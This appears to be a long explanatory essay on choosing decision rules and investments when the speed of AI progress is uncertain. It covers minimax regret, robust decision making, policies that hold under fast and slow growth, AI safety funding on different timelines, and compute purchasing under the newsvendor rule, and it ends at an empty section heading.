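Minimax regret also depends on probability more than it seems to. With two worlds and only two options, it always gives the same choice as expected value at p = 0.5, because each option's largest regret is the amount by which the other option beats it in the world where the other does better. Between A and B alone, the largest regret is $34 million for A and $18 million for B, so the insurer would choose B. B also has the higher expected value at even odds, $11 million compared with $3 million for A.

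### When each rule is defensible

Expected value is the natural rule when the insurer has some basis for judging p and can afford to lose. The usual argument for it, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, is weaker here because the same growth rate affects every decision about AI. A company that makes fifty bets on the 10x world could lose all fifty together. The rule can still make sense for a company whose AI spending is small compared with the rest of its business, since other income would cover the losses.

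The worst-case rule suits a decision-maker who faces ruin, a loss too large to survive. But the rule ignores every result except the worst. If a fourth option yielded (2.9, 25), the insurer would still have to prefer C at (3, 8), giving up $17 million in one world to gain $0.1 million in the other. A company that could easily survive a small loss has no reason to make that trade.

Minimax regret is easiest to defend when other people will judge the decision in hindsight. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may later have to justify their decisions to voters. Anderson and Zachary say that public bodies value a clear procedure without probabilities because it protects them from accusations of favouring particular firms.

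*The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises this reasoning at National Grid, the operator of Britain's electricity transmission network. It argues that neither sparing decision-makers discomfort nor deliberately avoiding probabilities is a sound basis for a decision. The worsened figures for C support the second point. Minimax regret selects B however likely the 10x world is, but at p = 0.05 B has an expected loss of $6.1 million, while A has an expected profit of $9.3 million. A planner who thinks the 10x world is that unlikely should not ignore its probability.

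When two scenarios are equally likely, minimax regret does almost as well on average as choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. Always choosing the lowest expected cost would give 0.325.

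The threshold rule works best when the minimum comes from outside the analysis, such as a condition on a bank loan or a legal requirement to hold reserves. Without an outside limit, a planner can set the minimum after seeing the results so that a favored option passes. The rule may also fail to identify a single option. Both A and C pass on the original figures if the insurer can bear a loss of $5 million, and no option passes on the worsened figures if the insurer needs a profit of $5 million.

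*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises two deeper doubts about robust satisficing. The first is that the rule may be plausible only because people implicitly assume that an option which works in more futures is more likely to work, which brings back the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. In the two-world test with a minimum of no loss, for example, A passes only in the 2x world and B only in the 10x world, so counting worlds favors neither, and the insurer has to ask which world is more likely. The second doubt is why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and count robustness as one of its merits.

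### The objection about irrelevant options

More strangely, under minimax regret, an option that the insurer rejects can change its choice among the others. With the original figures, the insurer chooses C. A consultant might then suggest option D, in which the insurer builds its own data centre, with results of (−40, 45). D raises the best possible result in the 10x world from 30 to 45, which adds 15 to every other option's regret there. The largest regrets are now 49 for A, 18 for B, 25 for C and 50 for D, so the insurer rightly rejects D but also switches from C to B.

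Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the effect to a customer at the butcher's who was going to buy chicken, hears that there is also goose, and asks for duck. Decision theorists say the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is the one chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that the worst-case rule never has this effect, since adding or removing options leaves the others in the same order. The same is true of expected value.

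People can exploit this flaw. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is cheaper than every other option in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding the right alternative. A supplier who wanted to sell B to the insurer could therefore propose D just to make B the choice, without expecting anyone to buy D. With three or more scenarios, comparing options two at a time can also produce a circle, in which y beats x, z beats y and x beats z.

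Savage accepted that it would be absurd to claim that the rule finds the best option, but replied that nobody claims this. It is a rule of thumb for people who reject probabilities or find their own too vague to use. Savage also suggested reading the rule as a compromise within a group, which fits a divided board well. If some directors are certain of the 2x world and the others of the 10x world, the first group believes that C gives up $3 million and the second believes that it gives up $10 million. Once D is available, the second group believes that C gives up $25 million, so it has a reason to ask for a different compromise. Savage saw problems with this reading too, because the number of people who hold an opinion does not affect the result and members could gain by misstating their beliefs.

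Later theorists have replaced the principle with a weaker one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a version in which adding an option must not change the choice among the existing ones unless the new option is strictly the best in at least one scenario. Minimax regret satisfies this condition. D could affect the choice only because it would be the best option in the 10x world.

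This suggests that, before calculating regrets, the planner should remove any option the organisation could not carry out. If the insurer could never raise the money for a data centre, D doesn't belong in the table. If it could, the $45 million is a real opportunity, and it makes sense to compare C with it. Anderson and Zachary also propose measuring each option against the median result in each world instead of the best. C then stays first with or without D.

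No adjustment removes the problem completely. Anderson and Zachary also prove that, for a broad class of rules based on standard regret, a rule can be immune to irrelevant options only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner can avoid this by using the regret table to see where each option has high regret and making the final choice on other grounds.

### Robust decision making

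The search for conditions that make a plan fail is the central idea of robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steven Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform military decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, set out the method in 2003 for policies whose effects last for decades.

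Robust decision making starts with a plan, whereas conventional analysis predicts the future and then finds the best plan for it. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and record where it meets its goals and where it doesn't. They then use statistical software to look for the simplest description of the futures in which the plan fails. The people responsible for the plan use that description to improve the plan, and the analysts run the model again. The analysts also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a different plan. For a choice between two options, the answer can be expressed as a break-even probability.

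*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method worked at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater use and recycling, and didn't account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 computed futures that ran to 2030, and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The method doesn't treat the futures as equally likely, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

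The analysts varied six uncertain factors, and the plan generally failed only when three changes occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of it that soaked into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The insurer's option C has a similar weakness, because it loses on expected value only when the extra building costs and the higher supplier prices are combined. A planner who tested one assumption at a time would have missed both weaknesses.

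RAND then tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare expected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in only about 30 of the 200 futures. The agency also chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Adding every improvement under consideration at the start would have prevented almost all the failures, but that plan was harder to carry out.

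The method can also expose an unnoticed assumption that has settled an argument. In 2007, before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the level of this compensation and the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

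The two-world test is a much smaller exercise of the same kind, and it needs no computer model. But it varies only the growth rate, so the planner has to think of the other dangers unaided. A large model can also miss dangers, because the analysts choose which assumptions to vary.

The insurer can now redesign C to fix the weakness it found. Suppose an AI supplier offers to guarantee capacity at a fixed price for a fee of $1 million, which would remove the $8 million surcharge in the 10x world. C then yields (2, 15). Its largest regret falls from 22 to 15, below B's 18, and it has the highest expected value for p between 0.30 and 0.40. Only the worst-case rule still favours C without the guarantee, because its worst outcome is then $3 million rather than $2 million. On expected value, the guarantee is worth buying if p is above 0.125. Before signing, the insurer has to repeat the sixth step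 and ask whether the supplier could keep its promise in a 10x world, where every other customer would want more capacity too.

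## Which decisions hold in both worlds, and which pay off in only one?

A planner can often guess whether a decision is robust, meaning that it does well in both worlds, before estimating any results. The guess depends on whether better AI will raise or destroy the value of what the decision provides, how long it will last, how long it will take to be ready, and whether the planner can change course afterwards. A one-world decision, which does well in one world and loses in the other, usually does badly on at least one of these counts.

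### Whether better AI raises or destroys the value

Companies that build products on AI models face this question whenever a new model comes out. An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, supplies it with information and limits what it can do. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a harness the company built for long tasks. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold at once, so engineers added resets that cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, so the resets became useless. Such leftovers can hold a better model back. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes from the same episode that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go out of date.

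Unlike the resets, which had made up for a weakness, another feature became more valuable as the models improved. On a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic let models summarise their earlier work so that they could continue past the text limit. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its budget for this. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

The same thing happens to assets that are not AI products. Anthropic's take-home hiring test for engineers became less useful as AI improved, and the company went through three versions because Claude kept beating it. Better AI also made a good version-control system far more useful. The number of code changes Anthropic's staff merged each day grew more than tenfold, and the system for storing and combining them became the company's biggest development bottleneck.

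The fictional insurer faces a similar choice. It could buy a product that splits long claims into half-hour steps, because today's agents lose track of the task on anything longer. Better agents won't need that product. The insurer could instead build a test suite from a few thousand past claims, each with the settlement that experienced staff agree was right. The suite would help the insurer choose between suppliers now and, in the 10x world, check each new model before trusting it with customers' money.

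The case for clean data depends on the work involved. Future models will probably be able to put old records into a consistent format cheaply, so paying people to do it now is closer to buying the claim-splitting product. Recording why the insurer refused a claim, or whether the customer later won an appeal, is worth doing now because no model can recover these facts if nobody writes them down.

### How long the asset lasts

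If an asset becomes worthless once AI reaches a certain level of capability, it lasts 3.3 times as long in the 2x world as in the 10x world, because a tenfold gain in capability takes one year in the 10x world and 3.3 years in the 2x world (the base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32).

Suppose the claim-splitting product becomes useless once agents can handle a four-hour claim unaided. The insurer's time horizon is now 30 minutes, so it has to rise eightfold, which takes three years in the 2x world and about 11 months in the 10x world. If the product saves $1 million a year, it saves $3 million in the 2x world and $0.9 million in the 10x world. At a price of $2 million, buying it is a one-world decision, because the insurer gains $1 million in the 2x world and loses $1.1 million in the 10x world. At a price of $500,000, it pays off in both, even though it may be worthless within a year.

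An asset with a short life can still be worth buying if it earns back its price quickly. The danger is paying for a temporary fix as if it were permanent, for instance by spreading its cost over five years in the accounts.

### How long it takes to bear fruit

A project with a long lead time opens in a very different world from the one in which it was planned. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that in the United States, approval to connect a power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and state reviews can extend the time needed to build a new transmission line to ten years or more. The table compares these lead times with those for a data centre and for the version-control system that Anthropic built for itself.

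| Project | Lead time | Growth by then, 2x world | Growth by then, 10x world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version-control system | 5 months | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | 4.3x | 126x |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 4 to 6 years | 16x to 64x | 10,000x to 1,000,000x |
| New transmission line | 10 years | 1,024x | 10 billion x |

Ten years of tenfold growth would raise capability ten-billion-fold, and nobody knows what that would mean or whether any measure of capability could rise that far. But a ten-year project that has to be ready by the time capability has grown a thousandfold would finish just in time in the 2x world and seven years late in the 10x world.

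A long lead time does the most harm when better AI destroys the value of a project before it is finished. A ten-year programme to train people in a skill that AI has taken over by 2030 produces graduates whom nobody will hire for that skill. But a transmission line that opens in 2036 will still be useful, because cities and factories will want the electricity whatever has happened to AI.

### Whether the choice can be undone

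The insurer can stop hiring claims staff and start again next month, so a pause commits it to very little. Dismissing experienced staff is harder to reverse, because many will have found other work by the time the insurer wants them back. Dismissals could pay off only in the 10x world. In the 2x world, the insurer's agents would reach a horizon of only an hour by the end of the first year, so it would still need those people.

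The time it takes to undo a choice also matters. The insurer can cancel a supplier contract by giving a year's notice, but in the 10x world it might spend most of that year using a system its rivals have already replaced.

Reversibility matters little for something like the test suite, which the insurer would want to keep in either world.

### RAND's division of policies

Governments can ask the same questions about policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It covers dates rather than growth rates, but the two are closely related because any given level of capability arrives sooner in the 10x world.

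Some investments seem useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these are technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. They build institutions that don't depend on a particular technology, so a team that learns to test language models could later test whatever replaces them. The case for other policies depends on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if it is close, while waiting to see what happens to workers makes sense if it is far off.

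People who expect AI to progress at very different speeds have arrived at a similar list of useful policies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by one group that expects AI to transform the world within a decade and another that expects gradual change, like the change electricity brought. Both want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Their agreement is better evidence than a list from one group, because each had reason to object to any policy that made sense only in the other's future.

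The two groups also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems. That rule may not hold for as long as the others. The group that expects fast progress thinks it might make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. In the 10x world, that could happen within a few years, so a law of this kind needs a review date.

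Some of RAND's own examples pass the lead-time test better than others. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, so a team that keeps writing new tests will stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark. The usefulness of monitoring depends on its frequency. A yearly report may be enough in the 2x world, but in the 10x world a government would need one every 3.6 months to see no more than a doubling between reports.

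Expertise can take even longer to build. Sarma and colleagues want governments to support research and train specialists continuously, whatever timelines they expect, because stopping and restarting is expensive. But a student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish after the yardstick has grown 32-fold in the 2x world and 100,000-fold in the 10x world. A government that wants expertise in time for the 10x world therefore has to hire people who already have it.

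The researchers accept much of this. They write that on the shortest credible timelines many of their preparations may not mature in time, and they recommend starting immediately on whatever can happen quickly. They defend the slower investments partly by arguing that unneeded preparation does much less harm than being caught unprepared. Still, although the aims on their list are "useful on any timeline", some ways of pursuing them are not. A ten-year route to government expertise, for example, is likely to help only in the 2x world.

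Some of the date-dependent policies, though, can be redesigned to hold in both worlds. Sarma and colleagues would have governments step up help for workers when job losses and falling wages show that it's needed. But they point out that retraining capacity, benefits that move with a worker between jobs, and room in the budget for higher unemployment pay all take years of legislative and administrative work. Governments therefore have to start building the system for delivering this help now, even if they don't spend the money until later.

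Safety rules can similarly be written to take effect once a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, rather than on a fixed date. In the 2x world, such a rule places little burden on developers until the ability appears. It works only if someone tests models before release, so the government again needs evaluation capacity.

### Anthropic's grouping of economic policies

Anthropic's 2025 paper sorts nine ideas about jobs and taxes in a similar way, grouping them by how quickly and severely AI disrupts the economy. Anthropic does not necessarily endorse the ideas, most of which come from outside researchers.

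| Scenario | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for on-the-job training; tax changes that favour keeping and retraining workers; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption | Aid for workers who lose jobs to AI; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast disruption | National wealth funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new taxes on business wealth |

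Closing tax loopholes is the safest of the four ideas in the first row. Governments need revenue in either world, and a legislature can amend a tax law if it works badly. Faster permits also help in both worlds, but they help more in the 10x world, where each year cut from a project's lead time avoids another tenfold increase in AI capability before the project opens.

The training grants are more doubtful. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass propose paying American employers $10,000 a year to take on trainees. The return depends on how long the new skills stay useful. During a six-month course, the yardstick grows 1.4-fold in the 2x world and 3.2-fold in the 10x world. During a four-year apprenticeship, it grows 16-fold and 10,000-fold. Short courses would be the better choice even if the skills stayed useful. In a later policy framework, Anthropic (2026) reports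 mixed evidence on traditional government retraining but significant income gains from shorter programmes that prepare people for jobs with particular employers.

The later framework sorts policies by the unemployment rate, with tiers at about 5%, about 10% and above any historical peak. Unlike the earlier grouping, it also raises the problem that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour falls permanently, because they tie people's incomes more closely to having a job. A tax credit for companies that keep their workers is a plausible example. The 2025 paper lists tax incentives for retention among the ideas for nearly all scenarios, but if most of those jobs will disappear anyway, the credit pays companies to delay layoffs and uses up money that the workers will need afterwards.

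Anthropic also proposes investment accounts for every American, starting before any disruption is visible so that the money has time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, an account of $10,000 would be worth about $19,700 after ten years but only $12,250 after three. The accounts would therefore do much less good in the 10x world, and Anthropic says in its framework that they cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon. Governments could partly correct this by funding the accounts with shares in AI companies, an option in the proposal, because those shares might rise fastest in the world where workers need the money soonest.

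Modernising unemployment insurance is a better candidate for both worlds. During the pandemic, many American states ran the programme on old computer systems and took months to carry out emergency extensions. A state that replaces those systems will benefit in the next recession, whether or not AI causes it. Transmission lines and good company records are also useful for reasons unrelated to AI, which is one of the better signs that an investment will hold in both worlds.

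### Planning for AI crises

Emergency planners need a different approach, because they have to prepare for events that may never happen. Mengesha and colleagues, whose pilot study was an earlier example of decision rules agreeing, propose capability-based planning. The planner works out what the government would need to be able to do in many different disasters, rather than predicting the most likely one. They cite Britain's pandemic plans as a warning. Influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

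No government could afford every capability on the resulting list, so the researchers favor those that would be valuable across many possible futures or would protect against the most severe ones at low cost. The second criterion can justify a capability that the government will probably never use, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance.

Coordination does best on the first criterion. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two actions that cost little and can start before a crisis: naming a lead institution for each type of emergency, and checking which working relationships already exist with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite a Chatham House study which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

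For the second criterion, the researchers compared the capabilities that existential scenarios and global catastrophes require, to find those that only the worst scenarios need. They found a single family, small enough to plan for: the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

The study identifies the capabilities a government would need but does not estimate their cost, so it does not show that this protection is cheap. In some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, the response needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitute for any of them. A government that had paid for 11 could therefore fail as completely as one that had paid for none. All but one of the 13 also need preparation in advance.

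The pilot is also more informative about the 10x world than the 2x world. When several scenarios fitted the same description, the researchers kept the most severe one. Most of their scenarios are closer to the "Take-off" future in the British government's own set of AI scenarios than to its "Slow Burn" future. In the 2x world, the case for naming a lead institution rests mainly on its low cost.

### AI safety work on fast and slow timelines

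People who work on reducing the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether to spread their effort across fast and slow futures or concentrate it where it would have the most effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely each future is from how much good a person could do if it arrived, which the paper calls leverage. People often merge these two questions in the debate. The paper compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045.

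One argument for concentrating on the fast future is that few people will have had time to act, so each person's work counts for more. The danger of AI seizing power from people is also probably greater in that future. Plans can be more specific, because today's companies and methods are likely to be the ones that matter. Work aimed at slow futures can wait, since there will be time for it if progress is slow.

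The last point is weaker than it sounds, because some work has to happen in sequence. If a research field takes ten years to build, the work can't wait until the ninth year. Resources also compound. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

To compare futures, Forethought multiplies two quantities:

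benefit of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a fast transition makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. It also estimates that the 2035 future would be worth 55% to 90% more than one in which automation came by 2045, largely because it expects authoritarian governments to have gained influence by then. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 future would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future.

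Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that bar. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a hurry. Forethought finds that work to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, has the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years, because such a future is then more likely. Forethought describes this as a rough research note, and the estimates depend on judgements about politics decades ahead that nobody can check.

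The probability of each future can change which one is better to prepare for. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 future or by one point in the 2035 future, and the later future is worth 1.4 times as much. The benefits are 2 and 1.4, so the researcher has more leverage in the fast future. But if the researcher thinks the 2035 future is twice as likely, the weighted benefits are 2 and 2.8, and it is better to prepare for the slow future.

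The same arithmetic suggests that people may give up on slow projects too easily. If a new organisation needs five years to produce results, a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes it pointless reduces its expected value by a fifth. That loss is smaller than the gap between many people's best and second-best options. At an 80% chance, the project would lose four-fifths of its expected value, and a quicker one would usually be better.

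It also matters whether work done for one future can be adapted to the other. A research community that forms around fast timelines can turn to other problems if progress slows. Some strategies that Forethought lists are harder to adapt. Outreach to school pupils and support for candidates for minor political offices take years to produce influential people. Shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful on fast timelines, because over a longer period those companies could lose their lead or their valuations could crash.

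### The case for one-world bets

An organisation that requires every project to be robust may end up with a collection of mediocre ones. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, observes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but that most will work only in some.

In this made-up example, a funder can make two grants and scores each option by its benefit in the 2x and 10x worlds. A general-purpose project scores (3, 3). Outreach to students scores (8, 0), because the students need years to have any influence. A detailed safety plan that relies on existing techniques scores (1, 8). Two general-purpose projects would score (6, 6), while one outreach project and one safety plan would score (9, 8). The specialised pair does better in both worlds, so a portfolio can be robust even if no single grant in it is.

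The funder could also put both grants into safety plans and score (2, 16). At even odds, the expected benefit is 9, slightly above the mixed pair's 8.5, but only if the second plan adds as much as the first. It would probably repeat some of the first plan's work, which is another reason to spread the money.

The argument works only if somebody prepares for both futures. If every funder assumes that others are covering the slow future, the field as a whole ends up betting on the fast one without deciding to. An individual researcher doesn't need to hedge and will often do better by specialising, but a funder or a government has to consider the balance of work across the whole field.

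Spreading bets across both worlds also requires that a losing bet lose only what was put into it. An employer that dismisses its experienced staff in one division and keeps them in another has spread its risk. But if a company borrows so heavily for the 10x world that it would go bankrupt in the 2x world, its other bets don't protect it, because it would not survive to collect on them. Bets can also damage each other. A campaign that wins attention by insisting that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 may leave its supporters with less credibility in 2035, when the slower projects need it.

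## What does it cost to be wrong about the upside?

A company that buys computing capacity years in advance may pay for machines that sit idle if the growth it planned for doesn't come, or have to turn customers away if it fails to plan for growth that does. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), too much capacity reduces AI companies' profits, and too little sends their customers to rivals.

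Managers can easily underestimate what it costs to buy too little capacity, because accounts show the monthly bill for idle machines but not the sales lost to a shortage. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that a company can also lose revenue when it orders enough capacity but the chips and data centres arrive after the customers do.

### The newsvendor rule

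Economists study purchases of this kind with a model called the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and a seller who runs out cannot get more. Buyers of AI capacity are in a similar position because the long lead time forces them to order before they know the demand.

Let Co be the cost of a unit that nobody uses, and let Cu be the profit lost when a unit is missing that someone would have paid for. Suppose demand will be either low or high, and p is the probability that it is high. A unit bought on top of what low demand requires earns Cu if demand is high and loses Co if demand is low, so its expected profit is:

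p × Cu − (1 − p) × Co

This is above zero, and the unit is worth buying, when:

p > Co ÷ (Cu + Co)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability from the insurer's example, calculated for one unit of capacity. If demand could take many values, the buyer applies the rule to one unit at a time and stops when the chance of needing the next unit falls to that probability.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave simplified figures in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In his example, an AI company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half to train new models and half to serve customers. The $50 billion spent on serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of serving capacity therefore brings in $3, a profit of $2, so Cu is 2. Each dollar of idle capacity loses $1, so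 Co is 1. The threshold is 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or one third.

A company with these figures should build for high demand even if it thinks low demand is somewhat more likely. If it has a full range of forecasts, it should buy enough capacity to cut its chance of running short to one in three.

As long as an idle dollar is a complete loss, the threshold is 1 divided by the revenue that a dollar of capacity brings in. To show how much the threshold depends on what the company counts, the table compares Amodei's simplified figures with Anthropic's actual results, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

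| Capacity counted | Revenue per dollar | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| Serving only, Amodei's figures | $3.00 | 0.33 |
| Serving and training, Amodei's figures | $1.50 | 0.67 |
| Serving only, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.84 | 0.15 |
| All computing power, Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | 0.48 |

A company that has to train better models just to keep its customers should count both kinds of capacity, so it needs to be much more confident before it builds. The actual figures are also averages, while the rule applies to the next dollar. If the most eager customers come first, extra capacity earns less than the average, so the true threshold is higher.

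Three other things move the threshold. A company can use idle serving capacity for research. If research recovers 40 cents of each idle dollar, Co falls to 0.6 and the threshold on Amodei's figures drops from 0.33 to 0.23. A company that is short of capacity may be able to rent some at the last minute. If renting costs twice as much, each missing dollar of capacity costs $2 and still brings in $3, so the company loses only $1 of profit and the threshold rises to 0.5. But if a customer who is turned away never comes back, the loss includes years of later sales. If that doubles Cu to 4, the threshold falls to 0.2.

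### How ruin overturns the rule

The newsvendor rule assumes that the buyer can survive any loss. That is reasonable for a newspaper seller with fifty unsold copies, but an AI company that buys far too much capacity may go out of business.

At the start of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year. Because data centres take a year or two to build, Amodei had to decide then how much capacity to have at the end of 2027. Two years of growth would bring annual revenue to $40 billion at 2x a year, $250 billion at 5x and $1 trillion at 10x. The next table applies Amodei's ratio of $3 of revenue to $1 of serving capacity and leaves out all other costs. Profits are in billions of dollars a year.

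| Capacity bought for | Yearly cost | Profit if growth is 2x | Profit if growth is 5x | Profit if growth is 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x growth | 13 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 5x growth | 83 | −43 | 167 | 167 |
| 10x growth | 333 | −293 | −83 | 667 |

Suppose 2x and 10x growth are equally likely. Buying for 10x has an expected profit of $187 billion a year, compared with $62 billion when buying for 5x and $27 billion when buying for 2x. Buying for 10x is also the right choice under the newsvendor rule, since a probability of 0.5 is above one third. But if growth turns out to be 2x, the company loses $293 billion in a year with $40 billion in revenue. It then goes bankrupt and loses the profits of every later year.

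When a purchase risks ruin, Co should count the future profits it would forgo as part of the loss. If those profits are worth $500 billion, the probability of 10x growth at which buying for 10x breaks even with buying for 2x rises from 0.33 to 0.56, so at even odds Co should no longer buy for 10x. If they are worth $2 trillion, the break-even probability rises to 0.78.

Repeating the bet makes ruin more likely. An AI company has to decide on new capacity every year. Suppose each year's bet has an 80% chance of tripling the company's value and a 20% chance of destroying it. After five years, the expected value is about 80 times the starting value, but the company has only a 33% chance of surviving.

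Shareholders may be more willing to take such bets than is good for the company's survival, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company with $50 billion of assets loses $293 billion, its lenders, landlords and suppliers bear the other $243 billion. They therefore have good reason to ask for guarantees before they build anything.

Buying too little capacity can also be fatal. An AI company that cannot train competitive models may lose all its customers, and Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic, by its own plan, will lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. But a company falling behind usually has some time to rent capacity, raise its prices or find a partner, while a missed payment on a data centre can ruin it within months.

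### Amodei's case for buying less

In the interview, Amodei used a harsher version of the calculation, in which a company commits to $1 trillion a year of computing power to match $1 trillion of revenue. Over a five-year contract, that commitment would total $5 trillion. He said that even $800 billion of revenue would leave the company bankrupt, and that no hedge could save it.

The conclusion also holds under gentler assumptions. At Amodei's ratio of $150 billion of revenue to $100 billion of total computing power, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would need to buy about $667 billion of computing power a year. If its revenue then grew 5x a year instead of 10x, it would be more than $400 billion short every year.

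Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one or two years. He was much less sure how soon customers would pay for them, since large companies have to get legal approval, check security and rewrite old software before they can use a new model. He guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, but did not completely rule out five years.

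A delay does far more damage to a company that planned for fast growth. If revenue arrives a year late, a company that planned for 2x yearly growth has half the revenue it expected, but one that planned for 10x has only a tenth, or $100 billion when it owes $1 trillion.

Amodei also doubted that $1 trillion a year of computing power would give a company much more than $300 billion a year would, because each further improvement in a model takes a larger increase in computing power. The largest purchases were impossible because the world could not produce $10 trillion worth of computing power by mid-2027. Anthropic therefore bought enough for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for the full tenfold growth. He thought the company had some protection if growth fell short, because it had good profit margins and relied on business customers, whose spending is steadier than consumers'.

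### Patel's objections

Patel could not see how this caution fitted with Amodei's predictions. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so he argued that a data centre full of geniuses should be worth trillions even if established companies were slow to hire them. The geniuses could also start their own companies and do AI research, which would make the next generation better still. Patel thought that if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of computing power, Anthropic would surely suffer from having less. He concluded that Amodei was behaving like someone who expected trillions in revenue to be about ten years away.

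Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was already building for his predictions. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, with that figure roughly tripling each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 cost would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion, shared across the industry.

Patel also asked whether Anthropic's forecast of a profit in 2028 meant that it was deliberately buying too little computing power. Amodei said no. In his account, an AI company has to decide how much computing power to buy before it knows what demand will be, so it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. If customers want more than expected, they take capacity away from research and the company earns more, but if they want less, researchers get the spare machines and the company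 loses money.

Patel was right that capacity has uses besides serving customers, which lowers the cost of a unit that customers don't use. But a company has to pay its suppliers every month, and it could run out of money before its AI researchers discovered anything it could sell. Patel's inference about Amodei's beliefs is weaker. Someone who gave the 10x world a 50% chance and someone who gave it 10% could both refuse the trillion-dollar purchase because it would risk the whole company, so a refusal doesn't show which of those odds a manager believes.

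### What happened in 2026

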